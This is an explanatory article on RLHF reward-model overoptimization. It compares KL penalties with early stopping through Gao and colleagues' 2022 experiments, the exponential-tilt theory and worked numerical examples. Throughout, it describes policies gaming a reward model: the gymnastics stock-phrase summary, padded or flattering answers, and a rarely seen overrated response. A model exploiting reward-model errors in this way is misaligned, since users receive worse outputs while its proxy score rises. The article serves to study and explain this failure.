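# Why KL penalties behave like early stopping in reward model optimization

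## What is being compared when a KL penalty is set against early stopping?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly on it. Past a certain point, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse. Two common safeguards limit how far the training goes. A KL penalty lowers the score more the further the model moves from its starting point. Early stopping keeps an intermediate version of the model instead of the final one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reported that in their experiments the penalty affected true quality much as early stopping would. Judging that claim requires knowing what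 each safeguard does and on what scale to compare them.

### Training against a reward model

The language model in training is the *policy*: for any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over responses. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to short summaries of Reddit posts. They started from a policy that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries, collected pairs of summaries, and asked paid labelers which of each pair was better. Their dataset came to 64,832 comparisons. The reward model takes a post x and a summary y and returns a single number r(x, y). Its training minimises the average of

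loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred summary) − r(x, rejected summary) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. A lead of one point corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring summary. Only differences enter the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Gao and colleagues put it at the average score of the initial policy.

The reward model then takes the labelers' place. Both teams used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score from the text so far. PPO raises the probability of tokens (words or pieces of words) that led to a higher score than estimated, and lowers it for those that led to a lower one. The cycle then repeats with fresh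 samples. For their 1.3-billion-parameter policy, Stiennon and colleagues used a million summaries in batches of 512, or about 2,000 rounds. Even in a run "without a KL penalty", PPO limits each update so that the new policy stays close to the one that generated the batch, but many small updates can still take the policy far from the initial one.

Training maximises a score called the *proxy reward*. Checking whether the responses have really improved takes a separate measurement. Stiennon and colleagues went back to human labelers for it. Gao and colleagues needed far more measurements than they could afford to buy from people, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They also used that model to label the comparisons on which they trained other, mostly much smaller, reward models. The *gold reward* is the score an experiment treats as the truth. When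 that score comes from a model, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, it doesn't capture any mismatch between the model and what people actually want.

Gold reward normally rises at first, because the reward model has learned something real about quality. It rises by less than the proxy reward, which noise alone would explain. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus an independent error, and the gold reward and error are both normally distributed. Selecting responses for high proxy reward then selects partly for error. If the gold reward and error have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average. But Gao and colleagues point out that gold reward never falls under these assumptions. It can fall only if the relation between the two rewards changes as training changes the policy.

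Their explanation is that optimisation pushes the policy towards responses unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were better throughout the comparison data, a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality and keep rewarding it after extra length stops helping. The reward models of Stiennon and colleagues tended to favour longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while human judges preferred it about three-quarters of the time.

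With enough optimisation, a policy's output barely resembles a summary. One heavily optimised policy summarised a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", followed by stock phrases that it also used in its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and an employee who watched Netflix all day. *Overoptimization* is the stage of training in which proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls.

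### The distance and the penalty

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a fixed *reference policy*, normally the initial policy before reinforcement learning. For one prompt,

KL = Σ π(y) × log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y, π is the trained policy and π_ref the reference policy. It is the average, over the trained policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much likelier each response has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

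Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one short and one long. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and training raises the long one to 0.9. The KL divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. If the reference policy had given the long response a probability of only 0.01, the divergence for the same trained policy would be 3.8 nats. The divergence grows steeply when a policy favours responses that the reference policy almost never produced. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes this property to the direction of the divergence. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives a different number (0.51 nats in the first example).

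For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change. Raising the probability of the long response from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a KL divergence of 0.020 nats, and raising it twice as far, to 0.7, gives 0.082. Gao and colleagues therefore measure distance by the square root, d = √KL.

A KL penalty puts this quantity into the training objective:

objective = expected proxy reward − β × KL,

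where the *penalty coefficient* β sets the price of a nat in units of reward. In practice nobody can sum over all possible responses, so Stiennon and colleagues gave each sampled summary the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

which averages out to the objective above. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log-ratio is a sum with one term per token:

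log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = Σ_i log( π(y_i | x, y_<i) / π_ref(y_i | x, y_<i) ),

where y_i is the i-th token and y_<i is the text before it. An implementation can thus subtract each token's share of the penalty at that token and add the reward model's score at the end. A single response can have a negative log-ratio, in which case the penalty adds to its reward; in the two-response example this happens to the short response, which has become rarer. Only the average can never fall below zero.

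Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the KL term. It encourages the policy to keep exploring and not collapse onto one kind of output, and it keeps the policy from producing outputs too different from those the reward model was trained on.

Suppose the long response has a proxy reward of 1 and the short one 0. Without a penalty, training pushes the probability of the long response towards 1. With β = 0.45, the objective is 0.50 at the reference policy, 0.73 when that probability is 0.9, and 0.69 when it is 1, so training settles near 0.9. (A later section derives the exact formula.) A developer could get the same policy by training without a penalty and saving the model as the probability passes 0.9.

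This agreement is unavoidable with two responses, since a single number describes every policy, but it can fail with three. Suppose the reference policy chooses equally among a short answer, an accurate long answer and a padded long answer, and the reward model scores both long answers at 1 and the short one at 0. One policy gives the accurate long answer a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. Another gives the padded answer 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. Both policies are 0.46 nats from the reference policy and earn a proxy reward of 0.9, but a reader would much prefer the first. Two training methods can therefore reach the same KL divergence and proxy reward but produce answers of different quality. Whether penalised and stopped runs differ in this way has to be tested by experiment.

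### The frontier plot

The comparison between a KL penalty and early stopping uses a plot of reward against KL. Each policy has two points at its KL, one for proxy reward and one for gold reward. A training method's *proxy frontier* is the proxy reward it reaches at each value of KL, and its *gold frontier* is the gold reward it reaches there. The word "frontier" is slightly too strong, because these curves come from actual runs and nobody has proved that no policy lies above them.

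A developer can trace such a curve in two ways. The first is to plot the checkpoints of a single run, which are copies of the policy saved during training. Gao and colleagues found that KL rises almost without interruption during training, so the checkpoints line up from left to right, and early stopping means choosing one of them. The second is to do many runs, each with a different β, and plot only where each one ends. A run with a large β ends near the left edge, and lowering β moves the end point to the right.

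The 2020 summarisation project is the historical example of a curve drawn from the end points of training runs. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with PPO at a range of penalty coefficients, against an earlier version of their reward model, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, human preference fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. The gymnastics summary comes from the most heavily optimised end of the curve, from a policy at a KL of about 250 nats. For summaries of at most 48 tokens, that is more than 5 nats per token, which makes a typical token well over a hundred times more likely than under the reference policy.

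The final KL depends strongly on the coefficient β. The project trained three policies from the same starting point against that same reward model, and they ended at 3.8 nats with β = 0.10, 9.4 with β = 0.07 and 19.0 with β = 0.05. Halving the coefficient therefore multiplied the KL by five. The same β can also lead to different KLs. With a later generation of reward models, β = 0.05 took the 1.3-billion-parameter policy to 18.0 nats and the 6.7-billion-parameter policy to 14.0. This is a good reason to plot KL rather than β on the horizontal axis.

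The sweep shows overoptimization as judged by humans, which most later experiments do not. It doesn't show whether the penalty did anything that early stopping would not have done, because it produces only one curve, with no checkpoints from an unpenalised run for comparison.

The same gap affects a result that seems to support the penalty. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, charts human ratings against the KL coefficient β. Ratings were poor at β = 0 and at β = 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. But the policy at β = 0 is presumably the end of an unpenalised run, quite possibly long past its peak. The chart gives no rating for an earlier checkpoint, which might have done just as well. Some practitioners already used the coefficient to choose how far the policy moved in KL. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*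 (2021) explains that the researchers generally chose β ad hoc to land in a KL range they thought reasonable, using β = 0.02 for most runs.

### Selecting a point or lifting the curve

A KL penalty may only select a point on the gold reward frontier that an unpenalised run would reach anyway. Or it may raise the frontier, so that a penalised policy has more gold reward than an unpenalised checkpoint at the same KL. Plotting gold reward against KL for both runs distinguishes these hypotheses, provided the curves cover the same range of KL, since curves that match at low KL can diverge at higher KL. Proxy reward curves can't distinguish them, because a penalty can increase the proxy reward gained per nat of KL without changing gold reward.

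If the penalty only selects a point on the curve, then β is a stopping rule, and its whole benefit comes from landing near the peak. Finding the peak takes gold measurements with either safeguard, so the choice between them depends on compute and convenience. Compute can matter a good deal. Stiennon and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter model took roughly 320 GPU-days. Each further coefficient in a sweep needs another run, while a single run can yield many checkpoints. To get past the peak, developers would have to change something other than β, such as the reward model, its training data, the measure of distance or the reference policy.

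If the penalty raises gold reward at a given KL, an unpenalised run stopped at its best checkpoint is still worse than a penalised run could have been. Developers should then keep the penalty even when they also stop early, and tune its coefficient β by comparing gold reward at equal KL.

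## What happened in 2022 when the penalty was varied?

Gao and colleagues made this comparison in one short experiment within a larger study. Most of the study is about how gold reward depends on the reward model's size and the amount of its training data, and β is zero in all those parts. For the penalty experiment, they trained the same kind of policy against the same size of reward model at several values of β, and plotted gold and proxy reward against KL for each run.

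### The set-up

The experiment reused the InstructGPT setting, in which the prompts are written instructions for many language tasks. The initial policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained it to imitate human-written demonstrations, going through the data twice. The 6-billion-parameter gold model came from InstructGPT. The proxy reward models had the GPT-3 architecture, plus an output that returns a single number. They ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters across the study, and the penalty experiment used one with 1.2 billion, the same size as the policy.

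To train the proxies, the team generated 100,000 comparisons and held out 10% to test how well each proxy predicted the labels. For each comparison, they sampled two responses to the same prompt from the policy and marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The labels were deterministic, so a gold lead of 0.1 points produced the same label as a lead of 3 points, although the usual formula converts these leads to preference probabilities of 52% and 95%. The team had also tried drawing labels at random according to the formula's probabilities, but the results were noisier.

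Deterministic labels carry no information about how close a comparison was, so the proxies' scores came out on the wrong scale. After the experiments, the team rescaled them to fit the gold model's probabilities on a validation set. They expected the scale to have had little effect on the reinforcement learning because their optimiser, Adam, is insensitive to the scale of the loss. That argument holds when β is zero, but with a penalty the scale matters, because doubling every proxy score shifts the best policy exactly as halving β would. The β values therefore mean little outside this experiment, but the comparison is still valid because the horizontal axis shows KL, not β.

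The appendix lists the settings for PPO:

| PPO setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Adam learning-rate multiplier | 0.004 | the size of each parameter update |
| Batch size | 256 | how much data goes into a batch |
| Timesteps per rollout | 256 | the length of each stretch of sampling, in tokens |
| Minibatches per epoch | 128 | how many pieces each pass over the data is split into |
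| Clipping parameter | 0.2 | how far a token's probability can move before PPO stops rewarding the change |
| GAE bootstrapping parameter | 0.95 | how far estimates of a token's benefit rest on actual rewards (1 means entirely) and not on the value function's forecasts |

These settings were mostly defaults, and Gao and colleagues warn that other settings might show different trends. Within the study, this warning matters most for the KL penalty.

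### What the curves looked like

One plot shows KL during training, with a curve for each penalty. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so the distance d grew at a roughly steady rate. Under the stronger penalties, KL levelled off. A policy in such a run can keep changing, because many different policies have the same KL, but its position on the horizontal axis of the frontier plot hardly moves.

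On the frontier plot, the gold curves for the different penalties overlapped. When a penalised run settled, its gold reward was about the same as the unpenalised run's had been at that KL. The penalty made gold reward settle earlier, but only because KL had stopped growing. In this experiment, β determined where a run settled on the gold frontier but did not raise the frontier. Gao and colleagues called the effect on gold reward "akin to early stopping".

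At a given KL, the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalised one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both runs have a gold reward of 0.6 at some KL, while the proxy reward is 1.0 without the penalty and 1.2 with it. The penalty has widened the gap between proxy and gold from 0.4 to 0.6 without making the responses any better, but a developer who can see only the proxy reward would conclude that it had improved the policy by a fifth. Elsewhere, the authors interpret this gap as a sign of how far a policy exploits the errors of its reward model. Because the gap was always larger with a penalty, they set β to zero in all their other experiments.

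The difference between the proxy curves also makes stopping rules based on proxy reward unreliable across runs. Suppose gold reward in an unpenalised run peaks when proxy reward reaches 1.0. A penalised run reaches 1.0 at a lower KL, where its gold reward is still rising, so the same threshold would stop it too soon. If the gold curves coincide, the same KL threshold would work for both runs.

Every point on these curves is an average over many prompts. Results on single prompts are much more erratic, so averages that agree can hide large differences on individual prompts. The appendix gives the example of one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", under best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With n = 10, the winner was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a sentence about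 a tornado, with nearly four times the proxy reward of "A sponge" but a gold reward of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, which the gold model mistakenly scored above the right answer, at 0.55.

### Three meanings of "equivalent to early stopping"

A run with a KL penalty could match an early-stopped run in gold reward, proxy reward, or the policy it produces. The experiment provides different evidence about each.

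Runs with different penalties reached the same gold reward at equal KL, but different proxy rewards. The paper claims only that the gold rewards matched, which is enough for someone who cares only about response quality and trusts the gold model to measure it.

Penalised and stopped training must have produced different policies wherever their proxy curves separate by more than noise, because average proxy reward on a given set of prompts depends only on the policy. How different the policies were is unknown. A reader of Leo Gao's announcement of the paper on the Alignment Forum asked for the KL between a penalised policy at convergence and an unpenalised policy stopped at the same KL from the initial policy. One of the authors replied that they did not have that data, or a figure for how much the entropy of the output (roughly, its variety) fell during training. Asked about trends in the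 text of the responses, an author said that they had not done much qualitative analysis.

Similar gold reward is weak evidence that the policies are close. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give a short answer, a plain long answer or a long answer that opens by complimenting the question. The gold and proxy rewards are both 0 for the short answer and both 1 for the plain long one, but the flattering answer has a gold reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 2. Policy A gives the plain long answer with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.1 each. Policy B gives the flattering answer with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.1 each. Both policies are 0.46 nats from the reference policy and earn a gold reward of 0.9, but A's proxy reward is 1.0 and B's is 1.7. The KL divergence between A and B is 1.46 nats, more than three times their divergence from the reference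 policy.

A forum reader drew much the same conclusion from the published curves. The reader had expected a KL penalty to differ from early stopping, and found the combination of results "pretty shocking". The proxy curves show that the two methods learn different policies that happen to have the same gold reward, although the gold curves alone would suggest that the policies are approximately the same.

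Gao and colleagues use a theoretical result by Korbak, Perez and Buckley, who interpret RLHF as Bayesian inference that starts from the initial policy. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this result concerns runs with varying KL penalties, whereas most of their own runs had none, and they justify applying it by the equivalence they had observed. But the theoretical result describes the policy, and the observed equivalence covers only the policy's gold reward. Applying the result to their runs is plausible as a source of hypotheses, which is how Gao and colleagues use it, but their data don't establish that it applies.

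### How confident the authors were

Gao and colleagues hedged this finding more than their others. They reported no "measurable improvement" in the gold frontier, so there may have been an improvement too small to detect. They also wrote twice that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the training settings a developer chooses in advance. The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2023 kept both the claim and the caveat.

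In the forum discussion, the reader who had asked about the KL between the two policies also asked whether the team had quantified the equivalence, since the plots were hard to compare by eye. The author replied that they were "just observing" that the gold curves overlap, so there was no estimate of how far apart the curves could be and still look the same. The author added that early stopping alone could reach any point on the frontier, but that the team was less confident in this result than in the rest of the paper because it had proved sensitive to hyperparameters.

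The reader who had noticed the difference in proxy reward asked for details of that sensitivity. According to the reply under leogao's post, the team had some evidence that other hyperparameters did not lead to the same behaviour, but had also seen the behaviour replicated in other environments. The reply did not include the names of those hyperparameters or a description of the gold curves they produced. In those runs, a penalty might have raised gold reward at a given KL, which would give developers a reason to tune the penalty, or lowered gold reward, which would give them a reason to drop the penalty.

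There is similarly little support from other environments. In a footnote about whether its results generalise, the paper mentions "visually similar results" in the setting of WebGPT, an OpenAI project that trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web. The footnote doesn't refer specifically to the penalty experiment. The published penalty curves all come from one environment, one policy size and one proxy size.

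The same reader also argued that a very large proxy trained on a great deal of data should closely approximate the gold model. If a penalty still raises proxy reward at a given KL, it should then raise gold reward too, and the equivalence with early stopping should no longer hold. The reader granted that a proxy much smaller than the gold model was more realistic.

The author who replied had no firm explanation for the higher proxy reward, but guessed that it came from the many extra steps a penalised run takes to reach the same KL. If so, the curves could also converge in the opposite way. If the extra proxy reward comes only from further exploiting the reward model's errors, it should vanish as those errors do, and the penalised proxy curve would fall to meet the unpenalised one. A penalty would then bring no gain in gold reward even with an excellent proxy. Repeating the experiment with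 a series of better proxies could distinguish between these two predictions, but the published penalty experiment used only one proxy.

Another limitation is that the study used one reward model to judge policies trained against another. In the ICML version, Gao and colleagues added that their synthetic method can give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that it probably underestimates more severely as the proxy approaches the size of the gold model. Reward models tend to make correlated errors, and any error the proxy shares with the gold model counts as correct in the experiment. The proxy in the penalty experiment had a fifth as many parameters as the gold model, towards the upper end of the study's range. If a penalty changes how much a policy exploits these shared errors, overlapping gold curves would not show it.

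### The limit already inside PPO

Even at β = 0, PPO still limited each update. Its objective contains an implicit penalty on

KL(π_old ‖ π) = Σ π_old(y) × log( π_old(y) / π(y) ),

where π_old is a recent version of the policy and π is the version that the update produces. The restriction comes from the clipping parameter in the table. Once an update has raised the probability of a successful token by 20% relative to π_old, PPO gives no further credit for raising it more, and the same applies to lowering the probability of an unsuccessful token by 20%.

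This differs from the explicit penalty in two ways. First, it reverses the order of the two policies, so it grows when the new policy gives little probability to responses that the old one often produced. Lambert notes that some reinforcement learning algorithms use this direction in their trust regions, the limits they place on the size of an update. For small updates, the order makes little difference. If the probability of the long response in a two-response example moves from 0.5 to 0.6, both orders give 0.020 nats.

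The more important difference is that π_old moves along with the policy. Suppose each update raises the long response's probability by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.6, then to 0.72 and then to 0.86. No single update moves the policy more than about 0.07 nats from the previous version, but after three updates it is 0.30 nats from the initial policy. PPO's clipping slows this movement but doesn't pull the policy back. The explicit KL penalty always measures from the initial policy, so its pull gets stronger as the policy moves away and can eventually stop the movement.

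Gao and colleagues point out that PPO's limit still indirectly makes KL from the initial policy grow much more slowly, provided the implementation is well tuned. They cannot explain why it seems to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty. By "overoptimization" they must mean the gap between proxy and gold reward, since gold reward at a given KL was the same with and without the penalty. They are saying that slowing the policy through PPO did not widen this gap the way the explicit penalty did.

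The experiment can't explain the difference, because every run used PPO, which already limits how fast a policy can move away from its recent versions. It compares runs with only this limit to runs that also have a penalty, and includes no run with a penalty but without the limit. The limit may also cause the sensitivity to hyperparameters. The learning rate and the clipping parameter determine how fast the policy can move, so changing them changes the unpenalised baseline. The paper does not report a test of this.

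## Why would a penalised run and a stopped run pass through the same policies?

The 2022 comparison has an idealised version that can be solved exactly. In it, a table with one adjustable number for each possible response replaces the language model, and a related update rule, the natural policy gradient, replaces PPO. Penalised and unpenalised training then pass through the same policies in the same order. The penalty only slows progress along this sequence and sets where it ends. The gold curves and the proxy curves must therefore both overlap in this setting, but in 2022 only the gold curves did. The idealisation explains why the gold curves overlapped, but the gap between the proxy curves must come from some way in which real training differs from it.

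### The policy a penalty settles on

For a single prompt, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that maximises the penalised objective:

π_t(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( t × r(y) ) / Z, with t = 1/β.

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(t × r(y)) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy is an *exponential tilt* of the reference policy, with strength t. A high KL penalty per nat gives a weak tilt.

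*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the formula for the proxy reward gives r(y) = β × log( π_t(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β × log Z. Substituting this into the objective makes π_ref cancel and leaves

objective = β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π_t).

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π_t is the unique best policy. In the example with one short and one long response, setting β = 0.45 multiplies the odds of the long response by exp(1/0.45), or about 9.2. Its probability becomes 9.2/10.2 = 0.90, the value stated there without proof.

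In the same identity, the penalty terms cancel for any policy π whose KL from the reference policy equals that of π_t. Such a policy earns exactly β × KL(π ‖ π_t) less proxy reward than π_t, so no policy with the same KL can earn more than π_t. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves the general version, in which a penalty on KL and a hard limit on KL have the same solutions. The highest proxy reward at each KL is therefore known, but a developer could not compute the highest gold reward from the reward model.

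A tilt also multiplies the probabilities of responses with the same proxy reward by the same factor, so their ratio stays as it was under the reference policy. In the earlier example with an accurate and a padded long answer, two policies reached a proxy reward of 0.9 with a KL of 0.46 nats by favouring one long answer over the other. The tilt gives each long answer a probability of 0.45 and reaches the same proxy reward with a KL of only 0.15 nats. A run that favoured one of them would add KL without raising the proxy reward.

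Sampling from the tilt doesn't require training. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) restates a classical method that draws a response from the reference policy and accepts it with probability exp( (r(y) − r_max) / β ), where r_max is an upper bound on the reward. The accepted responses follow the tilt exactly. When β is small, the method rejects nearly every response, so developers train a policy instead.

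### Unpenalised training on the same path

The adjustable numbers in the table are *logits*. The policy exponentiates them and divides by the total to get probabilities. Ordinary gradient ascent on expected reward changes the logit of response y at the rate

π(y) × ( r(y) − average r ).

Because of the factor π(y), the logit of a rare response hardly moves, however high its reward. The natural policy gradient removes this factor by multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures the size of a step by the change in the policy rather than in the logits. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that the ordinary gradient is the Fisher matrix times the vector of rewards, so the natural gradient is the vector of rewards, up to a constant that renormalising removes.

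Each logit therefore rises at the rate r(y). After training time t, it has risen by t × r(y), which multiplies the response's probability by exp(t × r(y)) before renormalising. This is the same exponential tilt, reached without a penalty. Stopping at time t gives the same policy as training to convergence with β = 1/t.

The equivalence also holds for steps of finite size. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that one natural gradient step on a table of logits is the "multiplicative weights" update from online learning, which multiplies each probability by an exponential of its reward advantage and renormalises. *On Linear Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for Finite MDPs* (2020) identifies the step as a form of mirror descent, a family of algorithms that penalise each step by a chosen divergence from the current point. With the KL divergence, a step of size η solves

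maximise: expected proxy reward − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ current policy).

So even "unpenalised" training of this kind solves a series of penalised problems, each with the latest policy as its reference. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives a closed form for the whole sequence of policies from the base policy onward, in a setting where each prompt leads to one response and one reward. Ten steps of size 0.1 multiply each probability by exp(0.1 × r(y)) ten times, which is the tilt with t = 1, or β = 1. Whether training continues forever or the penalty shrinks to zero, the policy in the limit keeps only the responses with the highest proxy reward, in the proportions the base policy gave them.

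*Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) points out that the update in this ideal case doesn't depend on how often each starting state occurs. Common and rare prompts therefore have the same tilt strength at any moment. A single β also has the same effect on every prompt.

This leaves the intermediate policies of a penalised run. With a penalty, the natural gradient on each logit is r(y) − β × log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ), again up to a constant. Suppose the policy is already a tilt of strength t. Its log-ratio is t × r(y) minus a constant, so each logit rises at the rate (1 − βt) × r(y). That is the unpenalised direction at a reduced speed. The policy stays on the path, and after training time s its tilt strength is

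t = ( 1 − exp(−βs) ) / β.

With β = 1, a penalised run takes 0.69 units of time to reach a tilt of 0.5 and 2.3 units to reach 0.9, and its tilt never passes 1. An unpenalised run reaches the same tilts in 0.5 and 0.9 units, and its tilt keeps increasing past 1. KL levelled off similarly in the 2022 runs under the stronger penalties.

### Early stopping in regression

Supervised learning has an older, less exact version of this result. Ridge regression fits a linear model by least squares with an added penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Early stopping instead starts with all coefficients at zero, follows the gradient of the unpenalised error, and stops at time t. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves that at t = 1/λ, the stopped fit's risk, its expected squared error in recovering the true coefficients, is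 never more than 1.69 times that of ridge. With each method at its best setting, the stopped fit's average risk is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge. But no rule for converting t to λ makes the fits identical. In a direction of the data with variance s, ridge keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the least-squares fit and the stopped run keeps 1 − exp(−ts). At s = λ = 1/t, those fractions are 0.50 and 0.63. The stopped fit does exactly minimise a penalised error, but its penalty weighs some directions differently from ridge.

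The regression paths separate because the gradient changes as the fit improves, and it changes faster in some directions than in others. Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so its gradient with respect to them, which is the reward of each response, stays fixed throughout training. If the update and the penalty also use the same measure of distance, here the KL divergence, then each stopping time gives the same policy as some penalty strength.

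### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilt as a Bayesian posterior, where the reference policy is the prior and exp(r(y)/β) acts as the likelihood. Maximising the penalised objective is then variational inference, which approximates a posterior by minimising a KL divergence to it. Without the penalty, the optimal policy produces only the top-scoring response, even if the reward function is perfect. They call this distribution collapse. On this reading, a natural gradient run repeatedly updates on the same evidence, and early stopping limits how many times that evidence is counted.

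The Bayesian view distinguishes between a target distribution that misrepresents what people want and training that fails to reach the target. Falling gold reward along the tilt path is the first kind of failure. A run that leaves the path is the second, although with a flawed proxy it may produce a better policy. The paper presenting this view acknowledges that it gives little help in choosing hyperparameters and doesn't explain why expected reward in earlier experiments grew roughly in proportion to √KL. The tilt formula partly explains this growth. If a prompt's proxy rewards are normally distributed under the reference policy with variance v, a tilt of strength t raises their average by tv, with a KL divergence of t²v/2 nats. The gain is then √(2v) times √KL. For other distributions, this holds only near the start.

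### Where gold reward peaks on the path

Along the path, the probability of each response changes at the rate

dπ_t(y)/dt = π_t(y) × ( r(y) − average r ).

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures* recognises this as the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which a type spreads in proportion to its advantage over the population average. Multiplying both sides by the gold reward g(y) and summing over responses gives

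d(average gold)/dt = Σ π_t(y) × g(y) × ( r(y) − average r ) = covariance of gold and proxy reward under π_t.

Gold reward rises as long as the reward model tends to give higher scores to the better responses among those the current policy produces. It peaks when the covariance between the reward model's score and gold reward, measured on those responses, reaches zero. This covariance can become negative later in training even if the reward model agrees well with human judgement on the reference policy's output. With many prompts, the relevant quantity is the covariance within each prompt, averaged over prompts, because training only moves probability between responses to the same prompt. Accurately predicting which prompts get better answers therefore doesn't help.

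Applied to proxy reward itself, the rule gives a variance, so proxy reward can't fall along the path. Dividing the two rates gives the gold reward gained per point of proxy reward:

covariance of gold and proxy / variance of proxy.

When gold reward and the proxy's error are independent and normal, this ratio stays constant because tilting a normal distribution shifts its average but doesn't change its variances or covariances. Gold reward therefore can't fall under those assumptions.

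A small example shows the turn. A prompt has four possible responses. A is useless, B is adequate, C is good, and D is a rare string of stock phrases that the reward model badly overrates. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.01. The responses' proxy rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 4, and their gold rewards are 0, 1, 2 and −2.

| Tilt strength t | Equivalent β | Probability of D | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Covariance |
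|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no training | 0.01 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.115 | 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| 0.67 | 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.595 | 1.78 | 0.78 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.87 | 3.31 | −0.85 | −1.71 |

At first, training mostly moves probability from A to B and C, and gold reward rises. D starts out too rare to have much effect, but its probability grows fastest. When D reaches 7%, the harm from more of D cancels the benefit from less of A. After that, further training lowers gold reward while proxy reward keeps rising.

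A developer who sets β at 1.5 and one who stops an unpenalised run at t = 0.67 get the same policy, which is the best one on this path. But it is far from the best policy at its KL of 0.22, where tilting the reference policy by the gold reward instead would give a gold reward of about 1.21. No choice of β or stopping time can recover the difference, because it comes from the reward model's error on D.

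A mistake of that kind can easily happen by chance. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) derives the KL and true reward along the tilt path in closed form, and gives an example with three options, where the first has a true reward of one and the others zero. The data compare the first option with the second a thousand times, but with the third only once. The third option wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, a reward model that fits the data perfectly scores it infinitely higher than the first, and optimisation settles on it. A reward model is most likely to be badly wrong about options that rarely came up in the comparisons, and a strong enough tilt will shift the policy towards the ones it overrates.

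### Where the two paths separate

The equivalence requires the natural gradient. In the four-response example, one ordinary gradient step of size 1 changes the logits of A, B, C and D by −0.36, 0.084, 0.243 and 0.033. D has by far the highest proxy reward, but its logit moves less than B's because only 1% of responses are D. The step moves the policy 0.033 nats from the reference. The tilt at the same KL has t = 0.284, which corresponds to a penalty of about 3.5.

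| Policy at 0.033 nats | A | B | C | D | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary gradient step | 0.376 | 0.352 | 0.261 | 0.011 | 0.919 | 0.852 |
| Exponential tilt | 0.395 | 0.315 | 0.265 | 0.025 | 0.944 | 0.796 |

The tilt necessarily earns more proxy reward, but it does so by producing the overrated response more than twice as often, and its gold reward is lower. Training to convergence with β = 3.5 would lead to this tilt even if every step were an ordinary gradient step, because the objective alone determines the policy at convergence. A stopped run's policy, however, depends on the path training takes. Ordinary gradients favour improvements among responses that are already common, which in this example are the ones the reward model scores correctly.

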